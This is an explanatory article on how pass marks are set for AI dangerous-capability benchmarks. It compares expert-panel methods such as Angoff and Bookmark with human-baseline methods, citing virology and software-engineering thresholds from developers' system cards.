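# Setting pass-fail thresholds on AI capability benchmarks and handling disagreement among expert judges

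## What a pass mark on an AI benchmark decides

A benchmark is a standardised set of questions or tasks, called *items*, for measuring what an AI model can do. A person or a program marks the model's answer to each item, and the *score* is usually the percentage the model got right. A score of 63% has no consequence until somebody chooses a *cut score*, which is the score on a particular test that separates two decisions, such as pass and fail.

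Schools and professional licensing bodies have long used cut scores, or pass marks. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, Zieky and Perie describe setting them as a multi-stage process of judgement involving policymakers, teachers and measurement specialists. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes the usual arrangement in AI. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, tests new models for them, and uses the results to help decide on safeguards and further development. A pass mark on a set of virology questions can therefore affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards.

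### From a sentence to a number

Writers on AI safety use "threshold" for several different things. One is a *capability threshold*, a description in words of an ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. Anthropic described one in May 2025 in the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release) for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company said stronger protections would be needed if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold contains no number and names no test.

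Nobody can score a model against a sentence, so Anthropic needed tests as a substitute. These included two long virology tasks, developed with three outside firms, in which a model has to design the workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic set two cut scores, 50% and 80%. They apply only to these tasks, because 80% on an easier virology test would indicate a different level of ability.

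A *risk threshold* is a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, not ability. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives that figure and sketches a possible AI equivalent, in which a company's release of a system adds 0.01% to the risk that someone with bad intentions obtains a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. If the company decided beforehand to accept an increase of at most 0.01%, that limit would be a risk threshold for the same danger that Anthropic's virology tasks address.

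The virology score is evidence about the ability, and the ability is evidence about the risk, but either inference can fail. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, so a model might score above 80% on written protocols and still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In practice, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers typically use capability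 as a proxy for risk and do not express likelihood and severity directly.

### When the high score is the bad result

On a driving test the candidate wants to pass, and a good performance earns the pass. On a test for a dangerous capability a high score brings safeguards, delay or a halt, and the result that lets a developer carry on as before is a low one. This makes "pass" a slippery word. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses "pass condition" for a result that places a model one safety buffer short of the capability threshold. (A *safety buffer* is the distance that a developer deliberately leaves between the score that triggers action and the level it thinks dangerous.)

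The reversal also changes which error is worse. Zieky and Perie point out that any cut score will pass some people who deserve to fail and fail some who deserve to pass, and that moving the cut to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Their example is the licensing of airline pilots, where passing an incompetent candidate is clearly worse, so an examiner has reason to set the cut high. For someone testing a model for weapons knowledge, the worse error is giving a capable model a failing score, so they have reason to set the cut low.

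False alarms also do harm, which limits how low the threshold should be. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by practitioners who design safety tests, warns that false alarms can lead to unnecessary constraints on development and deployment. It adds a less obvious harm, which is that people may lose trust in an evaluation that is too strict and then disregard it when a real risk emerges. If false alarms did no harm, testing would be pointless because a developer could put every safeguard on every model. Zieky and Perie make a similar point about schools, where the best policy would be to pass everyone if passing the undeserving did no harm. They say that how to trade one error against the other "is a matter of values, not of empirical truth".

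A developer can put the burden of proof on showing that a model falls below a threshold, as OpenAI did with its model Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity describes a model that can, for example, find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not classified Astra as critical at that point. But it could not rule the level out from preliminary tests, so it paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

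### Ruling in and ruling out

"Cannot rule out" has a technical meaning. A *rule-out threshold* is a score below which testers treat a dangerous capability as absent, and a *rule-in threshold* is a score above which they treat it as present. Most tests in Anthropic's 2025 card were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests set a higher bar, and they are harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants.

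Each virology task had two thresholds. A score below 0.50 ruled the capability out, a score above 0.80 ruled it in, and anything between called for more testing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored between the thresholds on both tasks, with 0.55 and 0.635. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one and 0.72 on the other. All four figures count the model's best result in five attempts. Although 0.83 was above the rule-in threshold, Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its level of concern, and its overall finding on Opus 4 was the weaker one, that it could not rule the capability out. It released the model with the stricter protections as a precaution, so by its own account the decision did not depend on the rule-in threshold.

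Many tests can support only one of the two conclusions. Anthropic had another threshold for software engineering, the ability to do a wide range of tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In one of its tests, the model had to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. If no more than 20% of a model's attempts reached a set quality, Anthropic would conclude that it lacked the broader ability. Opus 4 reached that quality in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both exceeded 20%. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning too easy to tell such models apart, and no longer valid for ruling anything out. It did not conclude that either model had the broader ability.

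This is reasonable because a model that cannot deduplicate a file very probably cannot do a day of varied engineering, while one that can may be unable to do much else. A second test of the same ability supports this. Anthropic gave the models 42 real software problems, each of which it expected to need more than an hour's work, and set the pass mark at more than half. Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average, which was below the pass mark.

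A set of "creative biology" questions had the same limitation. Anthropic expected models that scored badly on them to be unable to help with inventive weapons design, but it could not say what score would show that a model could help. More recent decisions still rely partly on this kind of argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to assist with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

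### The borderline candidate and the percentage score

To set a cut score, someone has to imagine a test-taker who only just meets the standard, whom educational testers call the *borderline candidate*. The cut score is the score that person would be expected to get. Zieky and Perie warn against picturing the average member of a group. The judgement has to focus on the point where the weakest person who deserves to pass can't be told apart from the strongest who deserves to fail. Leo Nedelsky, who published an early method of this kind in 1954, wrote of the "F-D student".

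For Anthropic's weapons threshold, the borderline candidate would be a model whose help to a science graduate had only just become significant. Zieky and Perie want judges who know the students, and they want to use real test-takers' scores as a "reality check" on the judges' guesses. The analogy with schools is somewhat weaker here because teachers have met many borderline pupils, but nobody can be sure of having met a borderline model. The test is supposed to find out whether a model is on that line.

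The expected score also depends on the items as much as on the candidate. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models that place item difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale, makes the dependence explicit. Its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success on an item depends only on the gap between the candidate's ability and the item's difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. Suppose the borderline candidate has an ability of 1. On an item of difficulty 0, the gap is 1 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. On an item of difficulty 2, the gap is −1 and the chance is about 27%. The same standard therefore needs a cut score of about 73% on a benchmark whose items all have difficulty 0, and about 27% on one whose items all have difficulty 2. A developer who set the cut score at 50% on both would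 in effect require an ability of 0 on the easy benchmark and 2 on the hard one.

The same gain in percentage points can also require a larger rise in ability near the top of the scale than in the middle. On the easy benchmark, going from 50% to 60% takes a rise in ability of about 0.4, while going from 90% to 95% takes about 0.75.

Most AI benchmarks still report the plain percentage. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what evaluations take for granted, argue that doing so assumes an unstated theory of capability. This is *classical test theory*, which dates from the early twentieth century and models an observed score as a true score plus random error, where the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability. In practice, this means averaging over the items as though each were equally informative. Item response theory makes a different assumption about what lies behind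 the answers, which can change results. The one-parameter form above still gives the same ability estimate to two models that take the same items and get the same number right, because that number fixes the estimate. Fuller versions add a second parameter for how sharply each item discriminates between strong and weak test-takers. Jo and Wilson note that these versions can give different ability estimates to two models with identical accuracy.

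Psychologists built both theories for people, and both treat errors as random noise. Jo and Wilson's deeper complaint is that AI models' errors are often systematic. A model's performance shifts with the phrasing of a question, the settings used to generate the answer and the surrounding context. A benchmark usually has only one phrasing of each question, so nobody can assume that these shifts cancel out. A model that scores 48% against a cut of 50% might well have scored 52% if the questions had been worded differently.

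### A choice that needs defending

Better measurement would make a benchmark score more precise, but it would not determine the pass mark, or cut score. Zieky and Perie write that there is no "true" cut score that a perfect panel with a perfect method could find, and that equally expert, well-meaning judges will differ. They distinguish the *provisional* cut score that a panel recommends from the *operational* one that policymakers adopt. Policymakers may change the recommended score because they fear one kind of error more than the other.

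The pass marks in Anthropic's 2025 card vary widely. On one multiple-choice virology test, the mark was the average score of human experts, 22.1%. It was a majority of the software problems, and a fifth of attempts on the deduplication task. For the long virology tasks, the card gives the 50% and 80% lines without showing how they were derived. The capability thresholds behind the tests also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

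Some choices of threshold are better than others. Gekker and colleagues ask that a capability threshold be reasonably convenient to measure, that it correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts looking at the results be able to agree whether a model has exceeded it. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of a system that insiders, such as software developers at a power company, could turn against their employer. The critical ability is moving from machine to machine within a network, and the threshold is doing so with a high probability of escaping standard security software. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same determination about a risk threshold. Such agreement shows that a threshold is clear, though it could still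 be set in the wrong place.

There are four main views on how to set the pass mark correctly. The first is that a panel of experts should set it by reading the test questions and judging how a borderline candidate would do, using documented procedures such as the Angoff and Bookmark methods. The second is that it should be based on human performance, so that a model counts as capable when it matches a defined group of people on the same questions. The third is that it should be based on the risk of harm. Under this view, the people setting the mark decide how much risk is tolerable, estimate the ability at which a model would exceed it, and find the corresponding score. The fourth is that no single score should be decisive, and that people should instead make an overall judgement of the evidence, which developers' safety frameworks often allow.

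## The view that experts should set the cut from the test questions

Supporters of expert panels start from the observation that test items can differ greatly in difficulty even when they look alike. In one part of the Stanford Reading Test, an examiner reads out a word and second-grade pupils have to find it among three printed words. In a reference sample, 88% found "girl" but only 56% found "firm", although both items test whether a child recognises the spelling "ir". The educational researcher Gene Glass uses this pair in *Standards and Criteria* (1976) to show that a rule such as "eight out of ten correct" means little until somebody has looked at the ten items. Glass went on to reject pass marks altogether, whereas supporters of expert panels conclude that experts should examine the items and build the cut score from them.

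A cut score set this way adjusts to the difficulty of the test. If a developer swaps in harder questions, the judges' estimates should fall, which lowers the cut score without lowering the standard.

Outsiders can also inspect how a panel reached its cut score. Anthropic's 2025 system card doesn't derive its 50% and 80% thresholds for the long virology tasks, so a reader can only accept or reject them. A panel records each judge's estimate for each item, so a virologist who thinks the cut score is too high can point to the estimates she disputes. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, a training module for people who run such panels, quote professional testing standards that call for this kind of record, including the judges' qualifications, their training and how far they agreed.

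Judges can set the cut score before anyone has taken the test, which Zieky and Perie count as a convenience. This could matter more for AI, because a developer that has published its cut score in advance can't quietly move it after seeing how its model did. In her 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard points to a related strength, which is that judges who ignore how test-takers actually perform can say how they ought to perform. She thought this was also the weakness of the approach, since judges with different expectations produce different standards, all of them defensible.

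### The Angoff method

William Angoff described the best-known procedure in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. The panel first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate. Each judge then estimates, for every item, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. Judges who are uncomfortable with probabilities can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the item right. For a multiple-choice item, the estimate should ordinarily be no lower than the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options.

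The sum of these chances is the judge's cut score. If a judge gives five items chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the cut score is 3.1 out of 5, or 62%. Adding works because the expected score on an item marked right or wrong is the chance of getting it right, and expected scores add up even if success on one item makes success on another more likely.

The judges then get feedback and can revise their estimates in further rounds. Zieky and Perie recommend asking a judge who gave one of the highest estimates for an item to explain it, then asking one who gave one of the lowest. They also recommend letting all the judges change their estimates without requiring them to agree. *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, a Cambridge Assessment study, describes some vocational exams from the British board OCR for which judges make their first estimates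 at home and discuss them at a later meeting. Organisers may also show the judges how real test-takers did. If the judge above learns that only 55% of all candidates got the second item right, she might lower her estimate from 0.8 to 0.5, which would lower her cut score from 62% to 56%. The panel recommends an average of the judges' final cut scores.

Two related methods use the same idea. In Nedelsky's method, which suits only multiple-choice tests, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. The candidate's chance of answering correctly is then taken to be one divided by the number of answers left. In Ebel's method, judges sort the questions into 12 groups by difficulty and relevance and estimate what percentage of each group the borderline candidate would get right.

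### How well judges estimate difficulty

The evidence on these estimates is rather discouraging. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, had 26 sixth-grade teachers predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test that their district had written. These teachers probably knew the candidates as well as any judges could. Even so, their predictions were not very accurate for the whole group, and were less accurate for the borderline group, which determines the cut score.

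Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, writes that judges typically overestimate how candidates will do on hard items and underestimate how they will do on easy ones. On a test with a wide spread of difficulty, much of this error cancels out. Suppose the borderline candidate's real chances on the five items above are 0.95, 0.85, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.15. The real expected score is then 2.95, or 59%, close to the judge's 62%. But on a test made up of only the two hardest items, the judge would expect 40% and the real figure would be about 28%.

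This could be a serious problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, which tend to consist of hard items. If judges of AI models make the same error, they will set the cut score too high, and a model that has reached the standard will score below the cut.

Reference points seem to help judges at least rank the items. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges a rating scale with sample items of known difficulty marked along it, and the average ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.73 with the items' real difficulty. That is decent, but a correlation doesn't show whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. A panel that rated every item exactly 20 percentage points too high would have a perfect correlation and a cut score 20 points too high.

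The best-known criticism of the Angoff method came in 1993, when the National Academy of Education evaluated the achievement levels on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of what pupils know. According to Lin, the evaluators Shepard, Glaser and Bohrnstedt called the method "fundamentally flawed" because they thought it nearly impossible to estimate how a hypothetical student on a boundary would do on a particular item. Lin also reports Zieky's suggestion that judges may instead be giving their opinion of how well a candidate *ought* to do. If he is right, a bad prediction is not exactly an error, but the cut score is no longer an estimate of what a borderline candidate would get, which was the reason for calling it a cut score for that standard.

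The dispute about the national assessment continued for years. In 2000, Ronald Hambleton and colleagues defended its standard setting in reply to a later evaluation from the National Academy of Sciences. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, gives the defenders some support on the narrower question of whether the procedure captures the cut score a judge has in mind. He used data from a pilot study for the 2005 mathematics assessment. For individual judges, the possible bias was large enough to considerably change the percentage of students above the cut. For the panel as a whole it usually made little difference, with exceptions mainly at the lowest of the three achievement levels. Averaging over judges apparently removes much of the individual inconsistency, but it wouldn't remove an error that all the judges share, like the one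 about hard items.

One possible remedy is Angoff's first suggestion, which was to have judges decide only whether the borderline candidate would get each item right, and then count the yeses. Cizek and colleagues describe a 1997 trial in which Impara and Plake had judges do this while thinking of one real borderline student. The final standard was similar to the one from the usual Angoff method, but the judges varied less and found the task easier. Judges in a 2002 study by Chinn and Hertz also found it easier, but their ratings varied more.

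Yes-or-no answers also lose information, and the resulting errors do not always cancel out across items. If a judge thinks the borderline candidate has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly, the usual method sets that judge's cut score at 60%. With yes-or-no answers, the same judge says yes to every item, which sets the cut score at 100%.

### The Bookmark method

Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996 as another way to make the task easier. Testers collect answers from a large group and use item response theory to place each item on a difficulty scale. They print the items in a booklet, one to a page, from easiest to hardest. A judge reads from the front and puts a bookmark after the last item the borderline candidate has mastered. Because the order comes from data, the judge doesn't have to work out which items are hard.

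Lin describes a typical panel as at least 18 judges who work in small groups and place their bookmarks three times. They discuss their placements between rounds, and before the last round they see what percentage of students the proposed cut scores would put at each level. The panel's choice is the median of the final placements. Lin counts 31 US states that had used the method, though she adds that its developers and their colleagues had written most of the literature on it.

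"Mastered" needs a number, and this is the *response probability* (RP), the chance of success at which a candidate counts as having mastered an item. Most Bookmark panels use 67%. To turn a bookmark into a cut score, testers take the one-parameter model from the previous section, set the chance of success equal to RP, and solve for ability:

RP = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

RP / (1 − RP) = exp(ability − difficulty)

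ability = difficulty + ln(RP / (1 − RP))

The difficulty used here is that of the last item before the bookmark. At an RP of 50%, the logarithm is zero, so the ability at the cut equals the item's difficulty. The logarithm is about 0.71 at 67% and about 1.39 at 80%.

Take a booklet of five items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a judge who puts the bookmark just after the item of difficulty 1. With an RP of 67%, the ability at the cut is 1.71. A candidate with that ability has chances of about 0.98, 0.94, 0.85, 0.67 and 0.43 on the five items, which come to roughly 3.86 out of 5, or 77%. Other values of RP give other cut scores from the same bookmark:

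| Response probability | Ability at the cut | Cut score (expected percentage correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 67% |
| 67% | 1.71 | 77% |
| 80% | 2.39 | 85% |

The cut score differs from the share of pages in front of the bookmark (80% here) because a borderline candidate will miss some of the earlier items and get some of the later ones. The difference can be large. In an example that Cizek and colleagues take from a British reading test for 11-year-olds, twelve judges all placed their bookmarks for the lowest level within the first six pages of a 50-page booklet, and the resulting cut score was about 15 points out of 50.

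The table shows that a setting the judge didn't choose can move the cut score by 18 percentage points. Lin worries that somebody could manipulate a cut score this way. The obvious reply is that a judge who understands the RP will move the bookmark when it changes, because a candidate has mastered fewer items at 80% than at 50%.

That reply is right in principle but doesn't fully work on a short test. Suppose the judge consistently has a candidate of ability 1.71 in mind. At an RP of 50%, the last item the candidate has mastered is the one of difficulty 1, and the cut score is 67%. At 80%, the candidate has not mastered that item, so the bookmark moves back to just after the item of difficulty 0, and the cut score is 73%. At 67% it is 77%, as before. The three cut scores differ even though the judge is consistent, because the test has no item at the exact difficulty where the bookmark should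 go. Wyse identifies two sources of bias: such gaps in the scale and inconsistent judges. With a few hundred well-spread items, the gaps would hardly matter.

It is less clear whether real judges adjust like this. Cizek and colleagues list as an open question whether judges understand and apply response probabilities any better than they estimate chances in the Angoff method. If they don't, the Bookmark method has mostly moved the hard judgement to another step.

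There is no settled value for RP either. Huynh argued for 67% on the grounds that a correct answer is then most informative about ability. Wang preferred 50% for the one-parameter model because it is mathematically convenient. Both reasons concern measurement and don't address how reliably somebody needs to do a task before it matters that they can do it.

### Same judges, different cut scores

A more direct worry is that the cut score depends on the method. In 1976 Andrews and Hecht had eight judges set a standard twice for the same national certification exam for professional workers, which had 180 four-option items. The judges came from the committee that had contributed the items. They used Nedelsky's method at one meeting and Ebel's at another. Andrews and Hecht varied the order and split the test in half so that memory wouldn't distort the comparison. Ebel's method gave a cut score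 of 69% and Nedelsky's gave 46%.

Glass, who reports the study, estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher cut score and 63% at the lower. He assumed that scores were roughly normally distributed and that the average candidate got half the items right, which seems low for a professional exam. With an average of 70% and the same spread, the pass rates would be about 53% and 97%. The gap would still be more than 40 points, so his conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed average.

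Some of the difference comes from a fault in Nedelsky's method. On a four-option item, a judge can only give the borderline candidate a 25%, 33%, 50% or 100% chance of success, depending on how many wrong answers she crosses out. If she thinks the chance is 80%, she has to choose between 50% and 100%. A judge who never gives 100% can't set a cut score above 50%. Shepard makes this point about the discrete steps and reports that studies consistently find that Nedelsky's method produces lower standards than other methods based on judging items.

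The 23-point gap shows that a careful procedure with qualified judges can give a badly misleading number without the judges noticing, though it is not good evidence that expert judgement in general is worthless. If Andrews and Hecht had used only the method that gave 46%, that figure would have looked reasonable.

### Whether every cut score is arbitrary

Glass drew a much stronger conclusion, that the idea of minimal competence was itself the problem. He thought most skills run continuously from none to excellence, with no natural point where competence starts. He wrote that anyone who names the lowest reading level at which a person can be a successful parent will soon meet successful parents who read less well. The same is true of secretaries' typing speed. He called the choice of whether to pass 30% or 80% of candidates "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". A journal version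 of his argument, published in 1978, started a dispute among measurement specialists.

His comparison with toxicology is good, but it may not support him. Toxicologists once spoke of a "minimal lethal dose", supposedly just enough to kill an animal of a given species. J. W. Trevan pointed out in 1927 that no such dose exists, because animals differ and a slightly smaller dose will still kill some of them. Toxicologists kept measuring lethal doses, but they switched to Trevan's replacement, the dose that kills half the animals. This threshold has a stated response probability, and it is useful even though nothing special happens at 50%.

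James Popham gave the usual reply to Glass. He accepted that standards are a matter of judgement but denied that this makes them capricious, because people can judge carefully, using relevant information and reasons they can explain. Shepard thought Popham was correct but that his reply didn't refute Glass. Careful judgement does not remove the error in a cut score, and people just above it are still practically indistinguishable from people just below it.

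Hambleton, Popham and Michael Scriven also argued that an imperfect standard is better than none. Glass disagreed, citing a Florida school district that changed its definition of intellectual disability in 1975. The district replaced its old rule, an IQ below 75, with several indicators that each had their own cut-off, and far fewer children met all of them. When term began, many pupils moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them, and after a chaotic month the district went back to the old rule. The district evidently had not worked out how many children the new cut-offs would affect. Bookmark panels now get that kind of information before their final round, so the example is a better argument against untested cut scores than against cut scores in general.

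Shepard's answer to the "better than none" argument is more helpful because she says when the argument holds. There has to be evidence that people will make the pass-fail decision with or without the test, and the benefits of having a standard have to outweigh the harm from its errors. The first condition clearly holds for the release of an AI model, because a company without a cut score will still decide in some other way whether to release it. The second depends on how good the test and the cut score are, which nobody can settle in general.

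Glass proposed judging change instead of absolute level. It is easier to agree that reading scores have got worse than to agree on what score is good enough. Developers do something similar when they compare a new model's weaknesses with its predecessor's. But a series of models can each improve slightly, with no single step looking alarming, until the total change is large. Somebody then has to decide how much total change is too much. Glass admitted that his proposal still requires a criterion, though he thought people would find it easier to agree on one for change than for absolute level.

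Most specialists now seem to hold a position between those of Glass and his critics. Cizek and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that panels translate a policy decision into a point on a score scale, rather than search for a boundary that already exists. Specialists who hold this view accept Glass's premise but reject his conclusion. On their view, a panel needs a reasonably clear policy to translate.

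### When the borderline candidate is a machine

No AI benchmark appears to have had a full standard-setting study of this kind, with a trained panel, estimates for every item, rounds of feedback and a published record. Zieky and Perie's planning figures for a single panel are 13 judges and four staff for two days, or 34 working days in all, plus some time for preparation and writing up, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The harder problem is that several steps of these methods depend on the candidate being a person.

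One of them is the meaning of "chance". For a school test, a chance of 0.3 means that 30 of 100 borderline pupils would get the item right. A developer tests one model, so 0.3 might mean that the model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at the item, or that 30% of models at this level would succeed. Judges need to know which meaning applies and how many attempts the model gets. Anthropic counted the best of five attempts on its virology tasks. In the Angoff example, the chances were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on a single attempt. If testers keep the best of five independent attempts at each item, the chances become almost 1, almost 1, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.83, and the cut score for the same borderline model rises from 62% to about 96%. The real rise would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and its attempts are probably not independent. Still, a panel that assumed one attempt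 would have set a cut score far too low for a test that allowed five.

The right response probability also depends on how many attempts the user gets. It makes sense for a licensing exam to require reliable success. But someone using a model to design a pathogen may be able to discard bad answers and try again, in which case 50% success on a step, or even less, could be enough. If the user can't tell good answers from bad ones, the model has to be more reliable to be dangerous. This seems a better basis for choosing a response probability than the statistical arguments for 50% or 67%, although it requires someone to think through how people would use the model.

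Judges would also have less to go on than Impara and Plake's teachers, who did poorly even with pupils they taught every day. A virologist on an AI panel may never have worked with a borderline model, so even if she knew a question about cell culture very well, she would have to guess how such a model would answer it. She might naturally picture a competent graduate student instead, and the panel would then be estimating human performance without measuring it.

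Real scores are also a weaker check on these guesses, because there are only a few frontier models at a time and there may be none near the borderline. The Bookmark method needs answers from many test-takers just to order the questions in its booklet by difficulty. If those test-takers are people, the order may not hold for AI.

Zieky and Perie describe the Borderline Group method, which might suit models better. Judges who have seen test-takers at work pick out the ones who seem borderline, without knowing their scores, and the cut score is the median score of that group. For AI, experts could spend some days working with several models, including older ones and versions with safeguards removed, and say which gave help that was only just significant. They would be judging help they had received, which is closer to what the capability threshold is about. However, the group might contain only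 two or three models, or none if every available model were clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

Zieky and Perie point out that if the panel's estimates are right, a borderline candidate should have about a 50% chance of passing. That may be acceptable in a school, but on a test for a dangerous capability, about half of the models exactly at the standard would score below the line and look safe. A developer that wants to catch most of them has to set its operational cut score below the one the panel recommends, however the panel arrived at it.

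## The view that human performance should set the cut

Supporters of human baselines give the test to real people whose ability they already know something about and take the cut score from the results, so nobody has to imagine how a borderline candidate would answer each item. A teacher, for example, can often say which of her pupils are borderline but may struggle to predict how one of them would answer a particular question.

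Zieky and Perie prefer this approach wherever it is practical. They think the best evidence is the scores of real test-takers whose work qualified judges have assessed. Teachers routinely judge pupils and supervisors routinely judge staff, so this task is more familiar than estimating probabilities. They also point out that every panel depends on norms, whether or not it looks at data. Nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because everybody has some idea of how fast people run.

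Human baselines are also useful for AI because borderline models are scarce, whereas a developer can find plenty of virologists and give them the same questions as the model. The virologists' scores also help outsiders interpret the model's score. A score of 44% on a virology test is hard to judge without knowing that virologists average 22%.

### Sorting people instead of questions

Suppose judges using the borderline-group method pick out nine people as borderline, who score 34, 41, 43, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52 and 90. The cut score is the median, 47. The mean is higher, at 50, only because of the person who scored 90, who probably wasn't borderline. The spread of the scores is also a check on the judges. If the nine scores had ranged evenly from 10 to 95, Zieky and Perie would say the method was working badly, perhaps because the judges had labelled people borderline when they didn't know how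 good they were.

The contrasting-groups method doesn't require anyone to find borderline people. Judges sort test-takers into those who are competent and those who are not, and the cut score is the one that best separates the two groups. Suppose 100 people of each kind take a 100-point test:

| Score | Not competent | Competent | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 30 | 2 | 6% |
| 20–39 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
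| 40–59 | 20 | 28 | 58% |
| 60–79 | 8 | 35 | 81% |
| 80–100 | 2 | 25 | 93% |

Most people who score below 40 are not competent and most who score 40 or more are, so the obvious cut is 40. That cut fails 12 competent people and passes 30 who are not competent, so it misclassifies 42 in total. A cut at 20 would misclassify 72 people, and a cut at 60 would misclassify 50.

*Sensitivity* is the share of competent people who reach the cut, and *specificity* is the share of the others who fall below it. A cut of 40 gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 70%. Raising the cut to 60 lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 90%. A cut of 20 gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 30%.

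The right balance depends on how bad each error is. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, Zieky and Perie put the cut where two-thirds of test-takers are qualified. If it is three times as bad, they put it where three-quarters are. On a test for a dangerous capability, missing a capable model is the worse error. If it is five times as bad as a false alarm, the cut belongs where about one model in six is capable. In the table, 20% of those who score between 20 and 39 are competent, which is more than one in six, so the cut drops from 40 to 20. Zieky and Perie recommend the method partly because it is the only one in their guide that lets users estimate how often each error will occur.

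The calculation assumes that the sample resembles the candidates who will later take the test. If only a tenth of those candidates were competent, instead of half, most people scoring between 40 and 79 would not be competent. If wrongly passing someone is as bad as wrongly failing someone, the cut would then move from 40 to 80. Nobody knows the right proportion to use for AI models.

The method also needs many people. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 at each level as a reasonable goal. *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* (Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi, 2018) examined tests of medical skill where the groups often had only about ten members. Researchers typically fit a normal curve to each group's scores and set the cut where the curves cross. One test of colonoscopy skill compared 11 trainees with 10 experienced doctors on two simulated cases.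 On one case, a single trainee passed and no experienced doctor failed, but the fitted curves implied that about 6% of experienced doctors would fail in larger groups. On the other case, seven of the ten experienced doctors failed.

Judges should also sort people without knowing their scores, or the method becomes circular. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, the assessors rated students as passing, failing or borderline just after scoring them on the checklist that needed a cut score, so the ratings were not independent evidence of who was competent.

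Even so, methods based on real test-takers don't necessarily give very different passing scores from expert panels. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* reports passing scores between 63.4% and 70.6% from the Angoff, borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods on one clinical test. That range is much narrower than the 23-point gap Andrews and Hecht found between two methods of judging questions.

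### How the Virology Capabilities Test got its baseline

AI developers mostly use a simpler method than either of these. They test one group, usually experts, and compare the model's score with the group's average. One of the most widely used baselines of this kind comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Many of the questions involve identifying what went wrong in an experiment shown in an image.

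SecureBio's post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the biosecurity organisation built the test. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed and edited without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

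To get the baseline, SecureBio asked each virologist which areas they knew best and gave them questions from those areas. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who provided baselines on this kind of test had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

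The virologists averaged 22.1%, which looks low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. With four statements, random guessing succeeds 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time, far less often than on an ordinary multiple-choice question.

The baseline is demanding because the virologists answered only questions in their strongest areas. But this also makes 22.1% a strange cut score for the whole test, although Anthropic used it as one in 2025. A single virologist would probably score lower on all 322 questions, since many lie outside any one person's field. The figure is closer to what a laboratory would get by sending each question to a suitable specialist.

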